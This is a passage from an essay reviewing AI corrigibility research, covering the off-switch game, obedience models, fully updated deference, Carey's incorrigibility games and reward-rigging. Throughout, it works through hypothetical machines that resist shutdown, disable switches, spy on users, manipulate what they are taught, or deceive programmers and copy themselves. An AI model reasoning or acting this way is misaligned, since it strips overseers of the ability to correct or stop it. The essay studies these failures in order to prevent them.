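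If the robot learns nothing first, its best choice is to make 50 of each item, which is worth 50 to Alice. If it first watches Alice make two of whichever item she prefers, it then makes 90 of that kind, which are worth 67.5 to her on average. If it could instead ask her for θ and get an honest answer, its choice would be worth about 67.8 on average, because it would know to make 50 of each when she likes the two almost equally. Either watching or asking therefore adds more than 17, but asking after watching adds only about 0.3.

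Alice also has a reason to teach the robot. Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she likes staples slightly better. If she makes two staples, they are worth 1.02 to her, but the robot infers that she clearly prefers staples and makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, they are worth 1.00, and a robot that interprets her choice correctly makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 from her own production and gains about 4 from the robot's. When both play optimally, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

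Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulation, where a person steered a robot around a grid to show it which places she valued. Across 500 random sets of preferences, the robot estimated her preferences better when she chose a path designed to teach than when she headed straight for the best place. The robot learned most when it expected her to make some mistakes. It could learn nothing from her path if it expected her to move at random, and if it expected perfection, too many different preferences fitted the same path.

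Stuart Russell, one of the paper's authors, wrote in slides that in solutions of this game the robot asks questions, asks permission, defers to the person and allows her to switch it off (Future of Life Institute, 2019). Asking questions follows from the value of information, as the office supplies example illustrates. Allowing a shutdown needs a separate argument, because Alice cannot stop the robot in that example. The optimal solutions also assume that the person and the robot can perfectly coordinate their strategies in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede is unrealistic.

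### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues made the separate argument in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which appeared in conference proceedings the following year. A robot is considering one action, worth U to a person. U is positive if the action would benefit her and negative if it would harm her. She knows U, but the robot has only probabilities for its possible values. The robot moves first. It can act at once (for example, by disabling its off switch), switch itself off, or tell her what it proposes and wait for her to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

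Both receive the same payoff:

| Robot's move | If she would switch it off | If she would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for her | 0 | U |

If she chooses rationally, she lets the robot go ahead when U is zero or more and switches it off when U is negative. The theorem is that waiting is then never worse for the robot than either alternative, and is strictly better than both if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

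To prove it, take any possible value of U. Acting gives U, switching off gives 0, and waiting gives whichever of these is larger, because she picks it. So waiting does at least as well as the alternatives for every value of U, and it must also do at least as well on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Here E stands for the average over the robot's probabilities. Waiting is better than acting when U is negative, better than switching off when U is positive, and never worse than either. On average, its advantage over the better of those two options is the smaller of the average harm she would prevent and the average benefit she would allow. The average for harm counts cases where she allows the action as zero, and the average for benefit counts cases where she stops it as zero.

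This is Good's theorem with a person in place of the test. The robot learns from her decision whether U is positive or negative, which is all it needs to know. A robot that defers gives up the option of overriding a refusal, but that option is worthless if she never makes a mistake. The argument holds even for a very confident robot. If it is 99% sure that an action will gain 100 and thinks there is a 1% chance of losing 100, acting is worth 98 and waiting is worth 99.

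Russell illustrates the game with a robot, Rob, that is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob considers the booking's value to Alice equally likely to be anything between −40 and 60. The average is 10, so booking outright is worth 10, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob asks, Alice approves the booking in the 60% of cases where it would benefit her, by 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The extra 8 comes from Alice rejecting the booking in the 40% of cases where it would harm her, by 20 on average.

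The advantage of asking shrinks as Rob becomes more certain. If the value lay between −10 and 30, booking would still be worth 10, but asking would be worth only 11.25. If it lay between 5 and 15, both would be worth 10, because Alice would never refuse. Even in the original example, Rob should book without asking if interrupting Alice would reduce the value to her by more than 8.

The value of asking also depends on Alice basing her choice on what is good for her. If she tossed a coin, asking would be worth 5, less than booking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to lightning striking the robot. A random shutdown contains no information about U, so a robot that expects one always does at least as well by acting or switching itself off as by asking. They connect this to the earlier work on indifference, where the best result was a machine with no preference about the button, whereas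 the robot in the off-switch game prefers to keep the switch working.

However, the game gives the robot a single decision and makes the person its only source of information about U, a limitation the paper acknowledges. It also assumes that she doesn't give misleading answers. It does not answer the example of the machine that drugs people, because it assumes that the robot's probabilities concern what is actually good for her, rather than a faulty substitute such as her internal satisfaction.

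### When the person makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a robot must weigh its own uncertainty against the person's mistakes. Their example is a car driving a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the child's judgement is poor, so deferring would be a bad idea. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting, and expects to lose if there is any chance that the person will choose wrongly.

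In the hotel example, suppose Alice judges correctly with probability r, and r is the same whether the hotel would be good or bad for her. Her correct approvals add 18r on average and her mistaken approvals subtract 8(1 − r), so asking is worth 26r − 8. Booking without asking is worth 10. If she is right 80% of the time, asking is worth 12.8 and Rob asks. If she is right 60% of the time, asking is worth 7.6 and Rob books without asking. The two options are equal when she is right about 69% of the time.

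Whether the robot defers also depends on the kind of mistake people make. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the model to any set of probabilities for U and to people who err at different rates over good and bad actions. If Alice approves some bad hotels but never refuses a good one, asking is never worse than booking without asking, because Rob would have booked the bad hotels anyway. But if she catches every bad hotel and wrongly refuses half of the good ones, asking is worth 9, and Rob books without asking. This robot bypasses people when it believes they would refuse good actions too often.

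Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their model, the person lets the robot go ahead with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−U/b))

where b measures how error-prone she is. With b = 10, she stops an action that would cost her 20 in 88% of cases, and one that would cost her 40 in 98%. With b = 40, she stops them in only 62% and 73% of cases.

They also assumed that the robot's probabilities for U form a Gaussian, or bell curve. Let m be its mean and s its standard deviation, which measures how uncertain the robot is. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, worked out exactly where deference ends. The robot defers only if

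|m| ≤ s² / 2b

A robot with m = 10 and s = 20 defers if b = 10, because m is below the limit of 400/20 = 20. Waiting is worth about 12.1 to the robot, compared with 10 for acting. If b = 40, the limit falls to 400/80 = 5 and waiting is worth about 7.9, so the robot acts without asking. With b = 10, the robot would also stop deferring if it became more certain and s fell below about 14.

The proof is short. Take the case where m is positive, so that acting is the alternative to waiting. Compared with acting, waiting changes the payoff by −U whenever the person stops the robot. The probability that she does so can be written as

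e^(−U/2b) / (e^(U/2b) + e^(−U/2b))

Multiplying a bell curve by the numerator, e^(−U/2b), lowers its centre by s²/2b and rescales it by a positive factor, but leaves its width unchanged. The difference therefore has the same sign as the average of −U / (e^(U/2b) + e^(−U/2b)) over a bell curve centred on m − s²/2b. This function takes opposite values at U and −U, so its average is zero when the curve is centred on zero, positive when the centre is lower and negative when it is higher. Waiting is therefore better than acting exactly when m is below s²/2b. By symmetry, the robot switches itself off without asking when m is below −s²/2b.

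As b approaches zero, the person becomes perfectly rational and the limit grows without bound, which recovers the original theorem. The limit is proportional to the square of the robot's uncertainty, so a robot that is twice as uncertain will defer up to an expected value four times as high.

Making a robot very uncertain about what people want can make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who sells robots to customers with differing preferences. Each customer gives her robot a noisy indication of what she wants. A robot that treated this indication as less reliable than it was had a stronger reason to wait for her, but it was less useful to her, especially when it had more actions to choose from. The robots were most useful when they were exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. If a robot like that is sure enough to bypass a particular person, making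 it defer to her means giving it less accurate beliefs or adding some other safeguard.

### Should a robot always obey?

Some of the same researchers later argued that a robot that wants to help should sometimes refuse an order. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car. The car should let its owner take over when she thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

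In Milli and colleagues' model, a person gives a robot one order after another, and the robot decides each time whether to follow it. The person knows her own preferences but sometimes gives an order that doesn't fit them. The robot treats each order as evidence of what she wants, then does whatever is best by its updated estimate. The researchers proved that the best such robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. The two behave identically only if the person always gives the best order.

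The robot can do better than always obeying because it learns from all of Alice's orders together. Suppose she prefers either tea or coffee and presses the wrong button one morning in five. In ten mornings she has ordered coffee eight times and tea twice. If the robot began with no idea which she preferred, the odds are now 4,096 to 1 in favour of coffee. On the eleventh morning she orders tea, which lowers the odds to 1,024 to 1, so the robot brings her coffee. A robot that always obeyed would bring the right drink only 80% of the time.

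The disobedient robot still takes the order for tea into account, but the earlier orders outweigh it. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots obeyed less and less as they learned, until they followed only the orders that were best for the person. The more mistakes the person made, the more a robot eventually gained by using its own judgement, although it also took longer to learn what she wanted.

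All of this depends on the robot having a good model of Alice. Suppose she likes tea when she has a cold, but the robot's model doesn't include colds. It will keep bringing her coffee on days when she wants tea. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about obeys less than it should, and may do worse than one that always obeys. If the model instead includes an irrelevant factor, such as the weather, the robot obeys more than it needs to but still does better than one that always obeys.

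They also proposed a way for a robot to notice that its model is incomplete. The robot can estimate her preferences by finding the ones that would make her orders so far most likely. With this method, it should nearly always obey her first order, because some set of preferences will usually make that order the best one. If it is about to disobey that order, its model has probably left out something she cares about, and it should do as she asks.

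Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide when to obey, but for now designers should choose methods that err towards obedience. A robot certain of its model would not choose to err towards obedience, because it estimates that it does better by disobeying.

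## The objection that a learner will stop deferring, 2015 to 2022

The robots in these models defer because people know something the robots don't, so they have less reason to defer as they learn. Milli and colleagues' simulated robots obeyed fewer orders over time, and in the off-switch game the gain from waiting falls to zero as the robot becomes certain. Researchers at Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), call this the problem of *fully updated deference*: once a machine has learned all it can from people, it has no reason to defer to them. They also argue that a machine can predict this, and may therefore resist a shutdown while it still has almost everything to learn.

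### Three candidate goals

The objection starts from a case in which uncertainty does produce deference. A machine believes that one of three goals is right, each with a probability of one third. No single outcome scores well on all three. The machine also believes that people, left to themselves, would act on whichever goal is right. In Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about the dispute between MIRI and Russell's research centre at Berkeley, the three possibilities are that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples.

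The machine starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer lunges for the off switch. It concludes that blue was wrong and gives each of the other two goals a probability of 50%. It can now:

1. carry on with blue paperclips,
2. switch to red paperclips,
3. switch to yellow staples,
4. make half of each, or
5. let her switch it off and leave matters to people.

An example with invented figures shows why a machine might let people switch it off. Suppose the machine thinks people are equally likely to want red paperclips or yellow staples. The best possible outcome is worth 1 if it makes what they want, and making the wrong item is worth 0. Guessing is then worth 0.5 on average, and so is making half of each. People are less capable than the machine, but they will aim at the right goal, so it values leaving matters to them at 0.7. Since this is higher than 0.5, it lets them switch it off.

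In general, let P(i) be the probability that goal i is right, Uᵢ(x) the value of outcome x by that goal, and hᵢ the outcome people would bring about if goal i were right. The machine prefers a shutdown to acting on its present beliefs when

Σᵢ P(i) Uᵢ(hᵢ) > maxₓ Σᵢ P(i) Uᵢ(x)

People can pass this test even if they are quite bad at pursuing their goal. With ten equally likely goals that have nothing in common, a guess is worth 0.1, and people pass if they do better. They fail if a compromise serves every goal fairly well, or if the machine is so much more capable that half its effort achieves more than all of theirs. If people's efforts were worth 0.3 in the example, the machine would make half of each and ignore the programmer.

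### Learning first

The machine's sixth option is to prevent the shutdown, find out which goal is right, and then act on it. Suppose this is worth 0.9, because the delay and the trouble of resisting each reduce the value by 0.05. That is more than 0.7, so the machine resists.

This is Good's theorem again, applied to goals. A machine that learns the right goal before acting can pick the best outcome for that goal, so its prospect before costs is

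Σᵢ P(i) maxₓ Uᵢ(x)

which is never less than the value of the best compromise. It is also never less than the value of leaving matters to people, provided that the machine can bring about any outcome they can. So a capable machine that expects to find the answer will rank learning first above everything else, unless the costs are high enough to change the order.

Astral Codex Ten illustrates the objection with a machine that wants to cover the universe in paperclips of people's favourite colour. People try to persuade it to shut down. They point out that if it goes ahead now, it will never be sure of the colour, but if it shuts down, they will fill the universe with things they like, many of them in the right colour. The machine asks what their favourite colour is. When they say red, it kills them and makes red paperclips.

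Learning that the machine hasn't done yet affects what it does today because it is choosing between plans. Its best guess is still worth only 0.5, but the plan of learning first includes the better choice it will make later. A lost driver with a map in the glovebox has a similar reason not to give up the wheel to a passenger who only roughly knows the way. The machine has an additional reason to act early, because it can't learn once people have switched it off.

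A machine could also stop deferring without becoming certain. In an exchange with Russell that Astral Codex Ten published, Yudkowsky argued that a machine stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence that would settle its remaining doubts. He argued that it can foresee that point and will defend itself in the meantime. Doubts that no evidence can settle don't make it cautious. If it ends up 60% in favour of red paperclips and 40% in favour of yellow staples, and expects nothing to change that, it will maximise the 60:40 average as if its designers had given it that goal from the start. *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, a discussion on LessWrong, makes the same distinction between being uncertain and expecting to learn more. On this view, whether uncertainty makes a machine careful depends on how much it still expects to learn. The post that opened the discussion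 cites a theorem according to which that amount soon falls to zero.

The invented figures also show what would restore deference:

| Change to the example | Leaving matters to people | Learning first, then acting | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.9 | Resists |
| It is far less sure of the goal, so a compromise is worth only 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Resists |
| Resisting costs another 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Defers |
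| After the shutdown, people would restart a repaired machine | 0.95 | 0.9 | Defers |
| It has a one in three chance of learning the wrong goal, which is worth 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Defers |

Making the machine less certain does not change its choice here, although it strengthened deference in the off-switch game. The added uncertainty lowers only the value of acting immediately, an option the machine had already rejected.

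The machine defers once it would lose more than 0.2 by disobeying. That loss could come from outside, as a penalty or a high risk of failure, or from the goal itself. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that an agent which cares about human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent to whether it evades people's orders, because the orders express those preferences. Such a machine would count disobedience as a loss in its own right. This is a good argument about a machine that cares about people's preferences in general, but it doesn't apply to one that cares only about their favourite colour.

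The repaired machine is a realistic addition, since people who shut down a faulty system usually mean to fix it and try again. But 0.95 is the machine's own estimate, and it will be that high only if the machine expects its successor to pursue one of the goals it already considers possible. If the programmer plans to install a different goal, the machine will value the repair at less than 0.7, perhaps at zero.

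In the last row, the machine doubts its own learning. It defers if it puts the chance of settling on the wrong goal above two in nine, or about 22%. This is closest to the programmer's own reason for stopping the machine, which is that she thinks it will draw the wrong conclusion from whatever it sees. But the machine may not keep doubting itself for long. If it learns that it tends to overrate staples, for instance, it can rate them lower and trust the corrected answer. It will keep deferring only if enough doubt remains after every correction it can make.

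Death in Damascus, a puzzle in decision theory, has a similar structure. A traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people's choices very well, has told him that either choice will be fatal. A deferring machine would have to believe something like this about its own conclusions, though it has a third choice, to shut down. Some non-standard decision theories can represent the traveller's situation, but designing a machine would require much more.

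If designers instead convinced the machine that it could never discover which goal is right, it would gain nothing by learning first, but it would also lose its reason to defer. It defers to people only because it thinks their behaviour depends on the right goal, and if their behaviour does depend on it, the machine can learn the goal by watching them. Suppose people would take the same action whichever goal was right, and that action was worth 0.7 by either goal. Watching them would reveal nothing, but the machine could take the action itself. Its best compromise between the goals would therefore be worth at least 0.7, and it would have no reason to hand over to them.

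### Information from other sources

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise part of this problem at the end of their paper. They warn that a robot with a source of information other than the person's decision may have a reason to disable the switch, learn what it can from that source, and then decide for itself.

The hotel example shows when this would benefit Rob. If Alice always judges correctly, asking her is worth 18, the most Rob could get even with perfect information, so no other source can do better. If she judges correctly only 80% of the time, asking is worth 12.8. Suppose Rob could read her private messages and learn exactly what the hotel is worth to her. If he still asked before every booking he knew to be good, she would mistakenly refuse one in five, and the plan would be worth 14.4, which is 1.6 more than asking alone. If he also disabled the switch, the plan would be worth the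 full 18, a further gain of 3.6.

So the warning applies when people make mistakes or when asking them takes a lot of time or effort, and one or the other will usually be true. As Wängberg and colleagues point out, the machine may reason better and faster than the person, but she knows more about what she wants. The machine could learn this from her messages, which would remove her advantage. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even when the machine knows her preferences exactly, she may know a fact about the world that makes its plan disastrous. But a machine that is good at finding things out can look for such facts too.

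Rob needs information, and talking to Alice is only one way to get it. Conversation is slow, Alice may be vague or embarrassed, and she can end it whenever she likes. Rob could avoid these problems by reading her messages and bank records or watching her through a hidden camera. A machine trying to learn what people value most could also stage an emergency and watch what they save. Yudkowsky expects a capable machine to "extract all the tangled info from the humans" and then pursue the resulting goal without them.

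A machine that aims to satisfy Alice will take into account that she hates being spied on only if privacy is among the things it thinks she could care about. If Rob believes that reading her messages would harm her by more than 5.2 on the same scale, he asks her about the hotel instead of reading them. The paperclip machine considered three hypotheses about office supplies, and none of them included a preference for privacy or for staying alive. A machine with hypotheses like those would have no reason not to take human input by force, even if it took that input seriously as a source of information.

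### Errors that evidence cannot correct

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, worked out several small games in which this kind of flaw makes a machine ignore a shutdown command. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the model in which the robot has to learn the person's preferences. MIRI supported the research.)

In the first game, a robot chooses between a safe route and a risky one. The safe route is worth 1 to the person, and the risky one is worth 2 in half of all games and −50 in the other half. Only she knows which kind of game it is, but the robot can learn this from her orders. The robot has the right payoffs in nine games out of ten. In the rest, a programmer's sign error makes it value the risky route at 54 instead of −50 in the bad case. The robot doesn't know that its payoffs might be wrong.

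The faulty robot takes the risky route whatever she orders, because it rates both 2 and 54 as better than 1. It can infer from her order that this is the bad case, but that only strengthens its preference for the risky route. She loses 50 in one game out of twenty, an average loss of 2.5 per game. The other games can add at most 1.45 to her average, so she expects to lose at least 1.05 per game overall.

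Carey then adds a place on the risky route where the person can order a shutdown, which is worth 0. This makes no difference, because in the bad case the faulty robot values shutting down at 0 and continuing at 54, so it carries on.

In the next version, the robot is hard-coded to obey a shutdown order. The person can now order the safe route every time and shut the robot down if it takes the risky one. A working robot takes the safe route, worth 1, and a faulty one stops, worth 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the robot can find a path around the place where the shutdown order works, a faulty robot takes that path because it knows it would otherwise be shut down, and the person is left with a loss again.

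Two patches also fail. A large reward for shutting down makes the faulty robot stop, but it makes the working robot stop too, so the game is worth nothing to anyone. The other patch, a simple form of utility indifference, rewards the robot for shutting down with exactly the value it would have expected from carrying on once it reached the button. The robot then stays on the path, and the button works, if the detour would leave it even slightly worse off. Carey calls this patch brittle because the robot will take the detour for a small gain, perhaps from using the button's parts for something else.

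The probabilities and payoffs in these games were chosen to make the person lose. If the worst outcome were −20 instead of −50, the first game would be worth up to 0.45 to her. But the faulty robot would still ignore every order, which is the more important result. This disobedience requires only an error that the robot does not consider possible. As Carey points out, the theorems about obedient learners assume that the robot reaches the correct posterior, which this robot never does, however much it learns.

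A check on the robot's predictions may miss the error. Milli and colleagues had suggested that a robot follow orders for a trial period, compare them with its model's predictions, and afterwards act on its own judgement only if the predictions were good. Carey describes a robot that treats two actions as the same, although one is better. When the person repeatedly chooses the better one, the robot predicts her choice perfectly and so passes the trial. It then confidently performs the worse one for ever. If the better action is to shut down, the robot will never obey a shutdown order.

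A shutdown button is there in case other precautions fail, so Carey concludes that it should work even if the designers made mistakes in the prior, the payoffs or the list of actions. A small, simple module that programmers could check line by line should be able to override everything else, and the machine should have no reason to damage the module and a slight reason to keep it. Carey thinks such a machine is feasible within the same framework but does not supply a design. The detour games suggest that it is hard to ensure the machine has no reason to damage the module and a slight reason to keep it.

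### If the right goal is among the candidates

Russell told Astral Codex Ten that the objection misunderstands the proposal. He argued that a machine could end up certain of a goal as bad as making paperclips only if its designers had assigned zero probability to everything else people might want. He said they should instead start it with a broad, weak prior, so that it would act cautiously, ask permission, and gradually converge.

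Defenders of assistance games can argue further that if the right goal is among the candidates and the machine's probabilities are sound, then 0.9 and 0.7 are fair estimates of how things will turn out for people, by their own standards. People can expect 0.9 if the machine resists and 0.7 if it gives in, so shutting it down would be a mistake, and the machine spares them the consequences by resisting. On this view, fully updated deference isn't a separate problem. The remaining dangers are that the machine has a bad prior and that competition will favour machines that act effectively over machines that hold accurate beliefs.

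I think this reply is correct as far as it goes, and it also makes the objection consistent with the off-switch theorem.

 

A person who always judged correctly would never switch off a machine that was about to do better than she could. So if a machine assigns an expected value of 0.9 to resisting shutdown and 0.7 to allowing it, its estimates imply that the people switching it off are making a mistake. Either they are mistaken, or the machine is measuring value by a different standard from theirs.

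People can't easily tell which of these is true, but they have to decide how far to trust the machine. Suppose they get 0.9 if the machine's prior is sound and 0 if it isn't. They should want it to resist only if they are more than 78% sure of the prior. If a flawed prior would lead to something much worse, say −10, they should be more than 98% sure. The machine doesn't make this calculation, because it has no hypothesis in which its prior is flawed. A commenter on *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, who isn't much troubled by the objection, describes a machine with a good enough prior as "aligned but not corrigible". That description seems right, since such a machine does what people want but they can't stop it.

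Russell also asked what was wrong with a machine that merely wants to keep observing. It can propose this as it would any other plan and leave the switch alone. People have no reason to refuse if the observing is harmless. If it uses scarce resources or blocks a railway line, they might refuse, and the machine learns from that. The invented figures give this some support. Learning without resisting is worth 0.95 if people let the machine finish and 0.7 if they stop it, while resisting costs 0.05 and so guarantees only 0.9. The machine therefore leaves the switch alone as long as it puts the chance of a shutdown below 20%. But the programmer lunging across the room has already raised its estimate of that chance.

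The two sides also disagree about how much a small error matters. Russell argued that if the machine's final goal were 0.1% off, people would still get at least 99.9% of what they could have had, far more than they would achieve unaided. Yudkowsky replied that every learning rule anyone knows how to write down ends up far from human values, so maximising the learned goal would destroy everything people care about. Astral Codex Ten does not take a side, but says the dispute depends on whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human goals that nothing can correct. Neither man gives evidence in the exchange for his claim about the size of the error.

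Even a reader who sides with Russell has to accept a narrower version of the objection. Designers of a system that is uncertain about its goal still need a learning rule that gives the right answer once the system has no more evidence to learn from. Many researchers became interested in corrigibility because they doubted that anyone could write such a rule, or because human behaviour may fit several goals equally well, however much of it a machine sees. An argument that sets misspecification aside therefore leaves out the case that worried them.

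There are still reasons for optimism. A machine may take a very long time to run out of evidence, and it could be useful while it still defers. Some of the worst errors also seem unlikely in a machine that is trying to learn what people want, because people's preference for staying alive is obvious. And if designers had a prior good enough for learning human preferences, they could train a system on it and inspect what it had learned before giving it any power.

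### Whether a good enough learner converges

A more ambitious reply is that the designers don't have to get the learning rule exactly right, because a machine that starts close enough will repair it. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, a forum essay, calls the range of starting points from which this works a basin of attraction. The essay sets three conditions. First, the machine must be willing to change its goal and accept that it can't judge the change by its present goal, since almost any change looks bad by that standard. Second, it must want the changes to bring it closer to what people value. Third, the changes must do so on balance, without taking it out of the basin along the way.

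The essay supports the first two conditions by arguing that a machine, unlike an evolved creature with purposes of its own, takes its purpose from its makers. A machine that understands this, it argues, will see that its goal ought to be whatever they intended, or should have intended, and will treat any difference between that and its actual goal as a defect to repair.

A machine could understand all of this without changing what it wants. If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, knowing what its makers intended gives it no reason to want the same thing. The essay accepts this, since its argument requires the machine to care about human wishes already. The reply therefore shows at most that a machine would move toward its makers' intentions from some range of starting designs. How wide that range is, and whether designers would land within it, remain open questions.

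Fully updated deference is a problem about the first condition. The machine in the example was willing to revise its view of which candidate was right, but it would not have let anyone revise the list of candidates or the rule by which it chose among them. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* clearly separates two tasks. The easier one is learning about the world, including what people want, which even a hostile machine would do. The harder one is specifying the rule that takes a description of the world and picks the goal to pursue. Humans and aliens could both use Bayes' rule for learning, but aliens would write a different rule for picking the goal, because they would want their machines to serve aliens. If the designers get this rule wrong, the machine has the same reason to protect it as the chess robot had to protect its goal of winning at chess.

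People might be able to get through to such a machine with enough evidence. A good reasoner that sees something it thought almost impossible should suspect that it has left out a hypothesis. If it gave a one in a billion chance (about 30 bits of evidence) to people being this frightened of its plan, and they are, it should stop and look for an explanation it hadn't considered. On this view, the machine is as patient as anyone could reasonably ask, and it stops listening only to people who keep changing their minds for no good reason.

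This would work if people's reaction surprised the machine, but a machine with a badly wrong goal can still predict people very accurately. The machine whose goal was to make paperclips in people's favourite colour would fully expect them to scream. Carey's faulty robot would expect the person's reaction too. It infers from the person's order that it has reached the bad case, but it assigns that case a value of 54. Neither machine has evidence that it is missing a hypothesis. More evidence about people will improve the machines' predictions but won't change how they act on those predictions.

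### Removing the pressure to resist

The remaining proposal doesn't rely on the machine's wish to learn. If certain instrumental pressures make machines resist correction, perhaps designers can stop those pressures from arising. Arbital's *Averting instrumental pressures* lists the ones that matter most:

- to improve itself as fast as possible,
- to make its programmers believe that its goals are the right ones, whether or not they are,
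- to avoid a shutdown, for example by leaving copies of itself elsewhere,
- to keep people from aborting its plans,
- to look for ways around safety precautions, and
- to model people in as much detail as it can.

Utility indifference was an attempt to do this for the shutdown button alone. A general method would be far more useful, because designers wouldn't have to find and treat each pressure separately. It would also have to avoid the fault of the penalty for killing, which left the machine to search for the next best plan that the penalty didn't cover. Arbital presents such a method as a hope and doesn't offer one. A modest first experiment might use a simple treasure-hunting game on a grid. The task would be to build a player that seeks the gold but has no drive to find out what is in the top right-hand corner, even when knowing would help.

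Later work has mostly continued to treat shutdown in isolation. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes to train agents that have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an agent prefers a good hour to a bad hour but has no preference between an hour and a year. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, it will maximise expected utility while ignoring how long it is likely to run. That would deal directly with the sixth option, because the machine in the example resisted in order to have more time to learn and then act, and an agent of this kind would give up nothing for a longer run. It would still want information within whatever time it had. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to convert a goal into a version that accepts updates. The paper claims that this method satisfies four of the five requirements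 that Soares and colleagues set out, and that an extension deals with the remaining one, which concerns building other machines.

Even if the proofs are sound, developers may not be able to train these properties into a capable system. But the proposals have one clear advantage over deference based on uncertainty, because they don't need the machine to have the right goal among its candidates, or to be uncertain at all.

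The last item on Arbital's list makes it awkward to combine the two approaches. A machine with no reason to model people in detail is less likely to read their messages or predict how to outwit them, but it is also less likely to learn what they want. In an assistance game, learning what they want is its only reason to listen when they tell it to stop.

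## Learners that influence what they are taught, 2015 to 2025

Good's theorem assumes that learning does not change an agent's goals. This assumption fails when a machine learns its goal from people, because it then judges outcomes by their answers. If the machine can influence those answers by choosing whom to ask or how to phrase the question, it may end up with a goal that is easy to achieve instead of the one people wanted it to have. Such a machine can seek human input while avoiding the input that would correct it.

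*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes how a machine with a good model of people might influence what they teach it. It could question them when they are tired, ask leading questions, or choose a person who will give the answer it prefers. People tend to react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train onto someone than to pushing someone in front of the train, so a machine that generalises from examples could get the rule it prefers by choosing which case to ask about.

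### Cake or death

Armstrong's main example comes from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. A machine is undecided, 50:50, between valuing cakes and valuing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmer first. Her answer will settle which of the two it values.

Suppose the machine judges its future actions by its current values, which are divided so that a cake and a death are each worth 0.5. If it asks, it has an even chance of baking one cake, worth 0.5, or causing three deaths, worth 1.5, for an average of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

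The obvious fix is to score each outcome by the values the machine will hold by then. Asking is now worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, which is more than 1.5, so the machine asks.

But the repair works only if the machine can't predict the answer. Suppose it predicts that the programmer will say "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and value it fully, which is worth 1. Not asking is still worth 1.5, so the machine avoids a question whose answer it already knows. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would give up something else to hear the programmer confirm the answer.

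A good Bayesian who knows what she will believe tomorrow already believes it today. This machine reasons that way about facts but not about its values, which stay at 50:50 until it hears the word "cake". Armstrong proposed to rule this out with a condition he called "conservation of expected ethics". For every goal and every action open to the machine,

average probability that the goal is right after the action = probability that it is right now

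The machine's values can still change a great deal. An answer may move the probability it assigns to a goal from 50% to either 0% or 100%, as long as it considered the two results equally likely beforehand.

The balance requirement has a loophole. Suppose the machine can make three of one thing but only one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. It expects a value of 1.5, because it will make three of the easier thing and value each at half, given the 50% chance that each goal is right. If a reliable source is about to tell it that the right goal is the harder one, it has a reason not to listen, because it would then make only one, worth 1. Yet the news would leave the probability of cake at exactly 50%, because the machine doesn't yet know whether cakes are the easier thing. Armstrong therefore required the balance to hold conditional on any fact, such as the fact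 that cakes are easy.

A machine that met this stronger condition would have nothing to gain by steering what people taught it. It would seek information about its values only to make better decisions. Armstrong admitted that he didn't know how to build one, and that the condition might be too strong to be useful.

As a fallback, he extended utility indifference from shutdown to goal changes, so that the machine neither blocks nor invites them. He notes that such a machine would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now.

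### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) generalized the problem in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They studied machines that learn a goal while pursuing it, as a machine must if people are to correct it while it works. They modeled a learning process as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible goal, based on the machine's complete record of actions and observations.

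The process is *riggable* if the machine can change which goal it will learn, on average, by changing what it does. It is *uninfluenceable* if the right goal is a fact about the world that the machine can discover but not alter:

P(goal | record) = Σ P(goal | world) × P(world | record), summed over the possible worlds

The machine's actions affect how much it finds out about which world it is in. They don't affect which goal belongs to that world.

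Suppose a machine may ask either Ana or Ben what its goal should be, and its rule is to adopt the first answer it gets. It knows that Ana will name goal A, on which it can score 10, and that Ben will name goal B, on which it can score 4. It asks Ana because that leads to the higher score. Since the machine already knew both answers, asking gives it no information and only lets it pick its own goal.

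If Ben is about to speak first, the machine has a reason to give up as much as the difference of 6 to keep him quiet. If its rule were instead to adopt the latest answer, it would have the same reason to stop Ben from ever correcting what Ana said.

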